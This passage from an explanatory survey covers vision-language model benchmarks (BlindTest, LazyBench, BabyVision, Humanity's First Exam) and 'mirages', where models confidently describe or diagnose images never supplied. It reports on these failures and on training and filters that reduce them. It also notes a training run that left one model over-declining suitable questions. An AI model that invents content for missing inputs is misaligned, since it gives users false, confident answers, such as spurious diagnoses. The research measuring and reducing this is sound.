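| Count the crossings of two lines (0 to 2) | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Name the ringed letter in a word | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.0% | 31.0% | 77.7% |
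| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.0% | 75.0% | 92.1% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.5% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |

The models averaged 58.07% overall, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. Guessing would score 24%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%.

In the test with ringed letters, the models located the ring roughly but not exactly. All four could recognize a red circle and spell out "Subdermatoglyphic", even with a ring drawn over it. When they named the wrong letter, it was often next to the right one. They also scored up to 13 points higher on English words than on a random string of letters, which suggests that some of their right answers were informed guesses.

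To test whether closeness caused the difficulty, the researchers redrew the images with more space. With three extra spaces between letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right letter 95% of the time. With the circles pulled apart, both Claude models counted them correctly at least 96% of the time. These models evidently understood the questions and could count that high. Some models improved less. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters, reached only 72% on separated circles. When the researchers straightened the coloured paths, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 30 points but GPT-4o gained only two.

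Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the familiar Olympic logo was also biasing counts of circles, which were arranged in two rows as in the logo. All four models counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. The images contained five to nine circles in equal numbers, and Gemini's accuracy of 20.25% was close to the 20% it would have scored by always answering "5". Answers of "5" were far less common with pentagons. If the logo was biasing the count, even Gemini's correct answers of "5" are not evidence that it was counting.

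Empty grids were also harder than grids with a word in each cell. GPT-4o correctly counted the rows and columns in 26.13% of the empty grids and 53.03% of those with words. The researchers suggest that models have seen more tables with text than empty ones. The words may also help by making the cells different, since an empty grid gives the decoder long runs of nearly identical patches.

### Right in the description, wrong in the answer

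A model that describes a photograph well can still fail a simple question about it. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens using LazyBench, a benchmark of 101 images with four questions about the same detail in each. For a photograph of a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless suit, the yes/no question is whether the suit has long sleeves. The multiple-choice and short-answer questions are about what the racer has on his upper body, and the fourth is a request to describe that part of his outfit.

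| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 78.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4V | 28.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 62.4% | 58.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7% | 52.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |

Models often correctly described details that they got wrong when asked directly. GPT-4o answered 40 of the 101 yes/no questions wrongly, but its description was right in 30 of those cases. A model is unlikely to describe something as unusual as a sleeveless racing suit without using the picture, so the features must have held that detail, and the wrong "yes" was a utilisation failure.

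The two kinds of error still tend to occur on the same images. GPT-4o described 85 images correctly, and these must include 55 of the 61 whose yes/no question it answered correctly. That is 90%, compared with 75% of the images whose question it answered wrongly. Some details were probably hard to extract in any form.

LazyBench exaggerates the gap in two ways. Zhao and colleagues chose images on which GPT-4V had already failed the yes/no question, so GPT-4V was bound to score low on those questions. The right answer to every yes/no question is also "no", so a model that tends to agree with whatever the question suggests will do badly even if it extracts every detail. The researchers left out the smaller LLaVA-1.5 because it tended to answer "yes" throughout. Multiple-choice questions avoid this second problem. GPT-4o scored only six points lower on them than on descriptions, compared with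 24 points lower on yes/no questions, so much of its trouble was specific to the yes/no format.

The figure was smaller but still large on ordinary questions. Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on 1,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. They used GPT-4o to write a matching description request for each question and to compare the answers. LLaVA got 192 questions wrong, but its description was right for 79 (41%) of them.

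They also asked models to describe the detail before answering. GPT-4V's yes/no score rose from 28.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.4% to 71.3%. Both models still scored lower on these answers than on their descriptions, so a model could describe the detail correctly and then give an answer that contradicted its description.

### Counting many objects

In BlindTest, models failed mostly when shapes touched or overlapped. Models also struggle to count separate objects when there are many of them. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) generated images with up to 50 non-overlapping objects, beginning with black discs on white. They then changed one property at a time, such as disc colour or background pattern, without moving any objects. They tested open models from the Qwen, Kimi and InternVL families.

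Besides the share of exact counts, they used the mean relative count error. For $N$ images with true counts $c_i$ and predicted counts $\hat{c}_i$, it is

$$\text{MRCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat{c}_i-c_i|}{c_i}$$

The error is relative to the true count, so an answer of 36 for 40 objects and an answer of 9 for 10 both have an error of 0.1. Most models had an average error below 0.1 with fewer than ten objects. The error rose with every further ten objects, most steeply beyond 30. On objects of various colours, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 10% on average, but gave the exact number for only 24% of the images. A person who glances at 40 dots also has to estimate, but can count them one by one if given enough time.

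Patterns made matters worse. Stripes, checkerboards and rings increased the error, whether they covered the background or the objects.

Counting accuracy depended on how the question was worded. On patterned backgrounds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error of 0.638 when the question asked only for the number of distinct objects, and 0.205 when the question mentioned a colour. For patterned objects, however, specifying pattern, colour and shape in the question reduced the larger Qwen model's rate of exact counts from 24.0% to 13.2%. The visual features were the same under both wordings, as with LLaVA-1.5's on/under answers, so these changes in accuracy must have arisen in the decoder.

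### Moving, shrinking and turning an object

People recognize a fish in the corner of a picture as easily as one in the middle. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do too, by varying the position, size, angle and background of objects and arrows in images. The 21 models tested were given two basic tasks, naming the object (out of 90 kinds) and telling which of eight directions an arrow points.

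GPT-4o got the arrow right 77.2% of the time across different rotations. The best open model, Molmo-7B-D, got 64.6%, and one version of LLaVA-1.6 got 19.4%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The models were much worse at naming objects. GPT-4o scored 31.5% across positions, and most of the others scored less than 10%. These scores are oddly low for models that routinely name objects in photographs, so the way the test drew or graded the objects may be partly responsible.

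There are other reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. For 13 of the 21 models, the accuracies under changed orientation and under changed background are identical to the decimal on both tasks, which is unlikely if the two were tested separately. The paper's robustness scores are also easy to misread. They are based partly on consistency, defined as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the variations, so a model that is wrong every time gets a perfect consistency of 1. Phi-3-Vision has a robustness of 100 for naming rotated objects, even though its accuracy is 1.8%.

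Fan and colleagues also measured how accuracy varied with position and size. Models were more accurate near the edges of the image than at its centre. The researchers had expected the reverse, based on theories of how vision networks gather information from neighbouring areas. Accuracy fell as objects shrank, then levelled off at its minimum below a certain size. They compare this to the limits of human eyesight. The effect of size agrees with BlindTest, where small gaps caused most of the difficulty. The effect of position is harder to reconcile with human vision, because people can look directly at whatever a question is about.

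### Models and children on the same puzzles

BlindTest assumed that people would find its tasks trivial, but *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested people, including three-year-olds. Its 388 puzzles draw on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They cover 22 types of task, such as solving mazes, spotting the odd one out and counting stacked blocks. *BabyVision* avoids pictures with much text and questions that need cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

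| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count matching patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the identical figure | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect items along tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Continue a rotation pattern | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Continue a mirroring pattern | 88.9% | 40.0% | 45.0% |

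The children, 20 in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), took a shorter test of 20 puzzles during a 45-minute class period. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above that level, and it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

On a test of 20 puzzles, a difference of 20 percentage points amounts to four puzzles, and all the children came from a single school population. The model's 49.7% can't be compared with any child's score, because no child took the full set. The comparison still shows that these models, which did well on university-level questions, were far behind young children at some visual tasks. It can't be used to give a model a "visual age", and the profile in the table doesn't look like that of a child of any age, since rotation patterns were among the models' better results and finding two identical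 figures was among their worst.

The models may have been at a disadvantage because they had to answer in words, whereas a child can trace a maze with a finger. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which could draw the answer onto the picture. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes or tangles of lines. These were different models on a different selection of puzzles, so the result doesn't rule out that answering in words hurts performance, but it makes this unlikely to explain the whole gap.

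### Humanity's First Exam

The models in *BabyVision* date from 2025, and progress since then has been fast. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tests current models on 544 questions that are easy for people. For example, models must count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

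The exam's main score is much stricter. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This applies the idea behind MMVP's pair accuracy on a larger scale. The top five models averaged 85.8% by this measure.

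Suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting any answer right, and its errors fall at random. Its chance of passing a family is then

$$0.97^{16}\approx 0.61$$

On the same assumption, models that get 96% to 98% on one try would pass between 52% and 72% of the families. The top five did much better than that, so their errors can't have fallen at random and must have been concentrated in a small number of families.

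The errors of the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were tightly bunched. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try and passed 92.4% of the families, but it would have passed only 70% if its errors had been random. If nearly all of its wrong answers were in the remaining 7.6%, about ten families, it was wrong there about three times in ten ($2.2/7.6\approx 0.29$). Someone who tried one of those questions once would most likely get a right answer and conclude that the model could do it.

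Reliability drops quickly below the top of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. But every model that Kelly and colleagues single out for comparison solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in four tries was enough.

These rates don't estimate how often an assistant fails on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to get each original question right, and the raters averaged 90.8%. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. The strict score can't be fairly applied to people, because someone who sees the same question four times will remember the previous answer.

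Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes about position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. So more than half of the wrong answers were of the kinds that BlindTest had measured two years earlier.

The exam has more questions with pictures than without, 316 against 228, which explains part of that concentration but not all of it. If 73% of the errors came from the 316 questions with pictures and at most 27% from the 228 without, the error rate per question was nearly twice as high for pictures, or higher still:

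$$\frac{73/316}{27/228}\approx 1.95$$

### Why longer reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had found something similar on BlindTest, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% and its reasoning version scored 71.59%. The open reasoning model QVQ scored 11.65 points below its non-reasoning counterpart.

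The design of VLMs may explain this. If a question asks for the third letter of each word in a typed sentence, the text contains everything the model needs. The model can copy out the words, number the letters and check the result, working with exact symbols at each step. With the neon sign, the model may extract more from the stored visual tokens by reasoning, but it can't add information that they lack. If the decoder misreads a letter's colour early on, the later steps use the wrong colour.

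Some visual tasks are also hard to put into words. In one of the *BabyVision* puzzles, three lines run through a tangle from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described one line's route ("curves down", "continues down, runs along the bottom"), but moved onto a different line at a crossing and arrived at the wrong bin. Such a description fits several lines at every crossing, and adding more of the same wouldn't identify the right one. A person keeps track of the line by following it with their eyes.

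By this account, reasoning should help when the features contain the detail but a quick answer fails to use it. That fits LazyBench, where models did better after describing the detail. It also fits the small gain Chen and colleagues found for the largest Qwen3-VL model, from 19.5% without reasoning to 22.2% with it. Cropping and enlarging part of the picture works differently, because the encoder processes that part again at a higher resolution. The models in Humanity's First Exam couldn't write code to do this.

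Other questions about pictures require inference. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark that the AI company Elorian made with Scale AI, containing 522 questions about images and short videos. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. One question is which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a flag. It is blowing towards the camera, but three leading models answered right to left on every attempt. A model could get this wrong by misjudging the shape of the cloth, or by judging it correctly and drawing the wrong conclusion about the wind. The benchmark mostly tests inference from a scene, so the gap between people and models does not measure perception alone.

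### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Errors of perception are similarly ambiguous. In BlindTest's smallest images, the smallest circles are about 55 pixels across and the narrowest gap between two of them is about 3 pixels, so the gap's whole width can fall inside a single 14-pixel patch. If a model wrongly answers that the circles overlap, the encoder may have lost the gap, or the decoder may have failed to use it or may be biased towards "yes" in uncertain cases. A wider gap would probably reduce errors in all three cases, so the improvement with spacing doesn't show which explanation is correct.

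A model's answers can sometimes help locate the source of an error. If a model describes the racer's suit correctly, or counts better when only the wording changes, the detail reached the decoder. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compared two LLaVA-OneVision models with the same type of encoder. The model with a 72-billion-parameter decoder was much better at naming circled letters than the one with a half-billion-parameter decoder, so the encoder can't account for all of the small model's errors. But when a model fails in every format and with every decoder, we can't tell from its answers whether the encoder lost the detail or no decoder has learned to use it.

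Researchers have explained similar mistakes in different ways. Tong and colleagues suspected the encoder. Fan and colleagues attributed the mistakes mostly to the connector, which they said aligns visual features poorly with the language model. Chen and colleagues attributed them to the attempt to turn shapes into words, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, who also probed the encoders' features, attributed them to the decoder.

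The cause of Gemini's answer of "5" for six, seven or eight circles is equally unclear. The image's features could resemble those of the Olympic logo, or the decoder could associate rings with the number five. Researchers can test the second explanation without knowing anything about the features by asking the same question without the picture.

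## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

A model that receives a question about circles but no picture has no visual features to misread, so its answer has to come from text. Removing the image separates language priors from the other two explanations. Benchmark designers had already used this check to remove questions that a model can answer without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) also examined what models wrote about the missing pictures, and found that the models usually described them.

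The researchers call such a description a mirage if it expresses no doubt and doesn't mention that the image is missing or hypothetical. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it has, such as a ball that isn't in the photograph of the terrier. If the model describes a terrier without receiving any photograph, the description is a mirage, even if it happens to be true because the user owns a terrier.

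### The Phantom-0 test

To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and crowds. They sent models each question with no image or further instructions. GPT-5 judged the replies, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty counted as a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

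The replies were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which celestial object an image showed, one model described Saturn's rings, another the polar ice cap of Mars and a third the dark plains of the Moon.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical images, 200 times each: a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a diagnosis could alarm them.

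The wording of the request had a large effect. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces the study used, but adding a line that said there was one attachment raised the rate in the apps to a similar level. The medical prompts also contained such a line. This line is a false claim that an image exists, so the higher rates with it partly measure how readily a model believes the user.

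### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues next tested four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

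The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model got 75% of them right with the images and flipped a coin without them, its mirage score would be about 67%. Chance matters less when questions have more options. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%, or 52% if both figures are measured from the 20% that guessing would give. Without images, GPT-5.1 still got more than twice as many right as guessing would, so the text must have contained a lot of information about the answers.

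Some of that information belongs in the question, such as a patient's history, which a doctor could also use to narrow down the diagnosis. The instructions for five of the six benchmarks also stated that models "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model had no permitted way to report a missing image. The mirage score therefore measures how much the text reveals the answer, and Phantom-0 is the better test of whether a model will report that it has no image.

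The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Its counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. The model got 335 of 1,042 questions right without images (32.1%) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run, but they make the general claim less certain.

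### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The most extreme result came from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers before fine-tuning.

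This doesn't mean that the model is better at diagnosis than a radiologist. It had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn patterns in them, such as which options tend to be correct after which wording. A radiologist has no reason to know these patterns. The result discredits the comparison between models and radiologists on ReXVQA, because a model can outscore radiologists without any of the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

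The explanations matter more for the question of shared concepts. If a text-only model can write a convincing account of what an X-ray shows, such an account from a VLM is weak evidence that it used the X-ray.

### Accuracy falls when a model is told to guess

To find questions whose text reveals the answer, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

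The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if an image were present. Another explanation is that telling a model to guess makes it put less effort into the problem. The experiment covered only one model's answers, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a benchmark designer who tests questions by telling a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

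### Whether B-Clean lowers scores by construction

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first takes the test without images. The filter removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the rest with images. The researchers applied B-Clean to three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
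|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

It is tempting to treat the drop as the part of each score that didn't depend on vision. But the filter also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on almost half the questions:

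$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 0.488$$

On MicroVQA the filter removed 77%, so chance could account for a large share of what it removed.

The filter tends to remove more easy questions than hard ones, because questions that are easy with the image also tend to be easy without it. This can lower a model's score, whereas removing questions at random wouldn't change it on average. If a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, a model might get all the easy ones right with the image and 60% without it, and 40% of the hard ones right with the image and 20% without it. The model scores 70% with images. The filter removes about 30 easy questions and 10 hard ones, leaving 20 easy and 40 hard. The model will get about 36 of those 60 right, or 60%, so its score drops by ten points even though the image helped it on both kinds of question.

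A related effect may explain GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on MicroVQA. The model got 37 of the 240 questions right, while guessing would average 48, or 20%. This could be chance, since a guesser would do that badly about one time in twenty. But the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it would also produce a low score if the model often gave the same answer with the image. Questions with a mistake in the answer key would also be overrepresented in the filtered set, because a model that knows the subject would have its correct answers marked wrong both with and without the image.

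B-Clean can therefore lower scores because of how it is designed, and the size of a drop doesn't measure how little a model uses images. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are only for comparing the models tested. Even these comparisons can depend on a few questions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but on the filtered MMMU-Pro they were only about five questions apart.

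### OpenAI's test with missing charts

OpenAI had run a similar test the year before, removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counting how often a model answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5's result made the problem look nearly solved, but the Phantom-0 results a few months later made it look widespread.

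One reason for the difference is training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed images and other important content from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The CharXiv test closely resembles this training. The 9% is also for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, while the Phantom-0 average covers models from three companies, some with reasoning turned off or reduced.

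The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate rates for questions with strict requirements for the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", and for questions with looser ones.

| Model (reasoning version) | Strict format | Loose format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to GPT-5.2's tendency to follow instructions when they conflicted with declining to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was loose. Even as descriptions of missing images became much more common, the share of ordinary ChatGPT traffic in which OpenAI's monitors found deception of any kind fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

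Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) measures deception on a sample of requests that resembles normal use, where missing images are presumably rare. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that include pictures. The nearest figure for an Anthropic model is in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Given 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, and the earlier Sonnet 4.6 did so 80.8% of the time. Those prompts weren't limited to images, so the result can't be compared directly with OpenAI's or Phantom-0's.

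Mirages remained common in other models in mid-2026. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples with no relevant image.

### What ignoring an image costs in training

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training produces mirages. Their first argument is about how little a model may lose by ignoring images. Training lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest average loss that any model can reach is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid Q,V)$, which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference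 is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Take a yes/no question whose wording makes "yes" 90% likely, with an image that settles the matter. A model that uses the image can bring its loss to zero. The best that a model can do without the image is to give "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is then

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

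If the wording made "yes" and "no" equally likely, ignoring the image would add an average of 1 bit to the model's loss. If it made "yes" 99% likely, ignoring the image would add 0.08 bits. Much of what a VLM learns to write is similarly predictable from the surrounding text.

This argument resembles the earlier one about CLIP, whose loss hardly changes if the encoder leaves out which way a dog faces, and it has the same limitation. As long as the image adds any information, a model must use it to reach the lowest possible loss. The formula therefore shows that the pressure to use the image is weak, but it can't show that a model ignores it. The pressure also varies a lot by subject. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points. A model could learn to rely on the image in some of these domains and neglect it in others.

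Their second argument explains mirages more directly. Ordinary training data always pair a question with a suitable image, so the loss puts no constraint on what a model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

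Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is how likely image $v$ is for question $q$, given the training data. People mostly photograph a mole because it worries them, so the typical image accompanying a question about a mole would show a suspicious one. This fits Gemini's tendency to diagnose disease. The averaging is an assumption, and the researchers didn't observe it inside a model.

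### Training models to decline

If models produce mirages because training never covers missing images, adding such cases to training should help. Ahmed and colleagues add them in a method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). In the first stage, the connector learns to match the question more closely with the right image than with wrong ones, using a loss much like CLIP's. In the second stage, the model gets each of 3,000 questions in four versions: with its own image, with a black image, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and with an unrelated image. It learns to answer the first version and decline the other three.

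The researchers trained ten open models, some more than once, and tested them on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. They counted a reply to a blank or wrong image as a mirage if it treated the image as the one the question was about. The mirage rate fell in all 15 training runs, from 0.45–0.88 before training to 0.03–0.18 after. Both sets of rates are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's mirage verdicts in a sample.

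Training also made the models decline more often to answer questions about suitable images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of the time before training and between 3.5% and 25% of the time afterwards, depending on the training run's random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of the time, and its accuracy on suitable images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. That run also had the lowest mirage rate, partly because it declined too often.

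In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training examples to find out which ones mattered.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | Mirages, unrelated image | Declined on suitable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Suitable images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
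| Suitable and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Suitable images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on suitable images made mirages nearly universal, as the second argument predicts. Learning to decline unanswerable questions about suitable images didn't help, so a general willingness to refuse isn't enough, and the training examples had to include unsuitable images.

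The results support the first argument much less. When the researchers trained a model on the contrast they had derived from it, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. Using only the simpler contrast from TIDE's first stage raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. TIDE's success is therefore evidence that models lacked practice with missing images, but it provides little evidence about whether they had learned to neglect the images they received.

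A separate program can also catch mirages without retraining the model. Miah and colleagues compare the question with the patches of the image inside a frozen CLIP encoder and withhold the answer if the two don't match, which lowered the mirage rate to 7.5%. CLIP can detect whether an image is of the relevant kind even though it struggles to distinguish left from right. Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar filter built on SigLIP. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B it stopped as many mirages as TIDE did. But a filter can't improve the answers it lets through, and the filtered model answered only 38.4% of the questions about suitable images correctly, compared with 45.4% for the model retrained with TIDE.

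### Probes that predict mirages

Text can also decide the answer when an image is present, which is much harder to detect. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They collected each model's answers with and without the image. They labelled the with-image answer "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model had objected to the missing image. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the label.

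Rewording a question sometimes changed the label, which produced pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. Simple probes of the decoder's main activations, trained on such pairs, were right 57% to 75% of the time on individual benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. This suggests that the activations contain some, but not much, information about the label beyond what is in the answers' text.

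Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97%. But the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so a measure of how much the image changed the activations was bound to predict them well.

The researchers found no trace of the labels in the vision encoder or the connector. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both members of a pair have the same image and differ only in the question.

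Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages are of two kinds. In one, the answer comes straight from a language prior. In the other, the model builds a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording of a question gives little help with the answer. They also point out that 98% of the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD were to questions that a person would need the image to answer. But so were 99% of the non-mirage answers, so the figure reflects the dataset's questions and doesn't distinguish mirages from other answers. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and did not test it by altering activations.

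A more basic weakness is that the labels can't show whether the model used the photograph when the expected answer is also the true one. If the dog in the photograph has four legs, for example, the two answers agree either way.

### Using an image that is present

A model could make full use of every image it gets and still produce mirages, because ordinary training never teaches it what to do when an image is missing. GPT-5's reasoning version, for example, answered questions about missing charts in 9% of cases after it was trained to report when something was missing. That training did not require it to get better at reading charts.

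The filtered MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that models do use images. None of the three models could answer the remaining 428 questions without the images, and with the images they got 67% to 73% right. If the images had made no difference, the models would have kept giving the same wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

Mirages weaken the argument that models share our visual concepts because they describe images fluently. A model that received no photograph can write a good paragraph about a terrier in a garden, including its collar and the evening light. The paragraph is evidence about vision only if a different photograph would have led to a different paragraph, which researchers can test by changing the image and checking whether the description changes.

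## Answers when the image is altered or contradicts expectation

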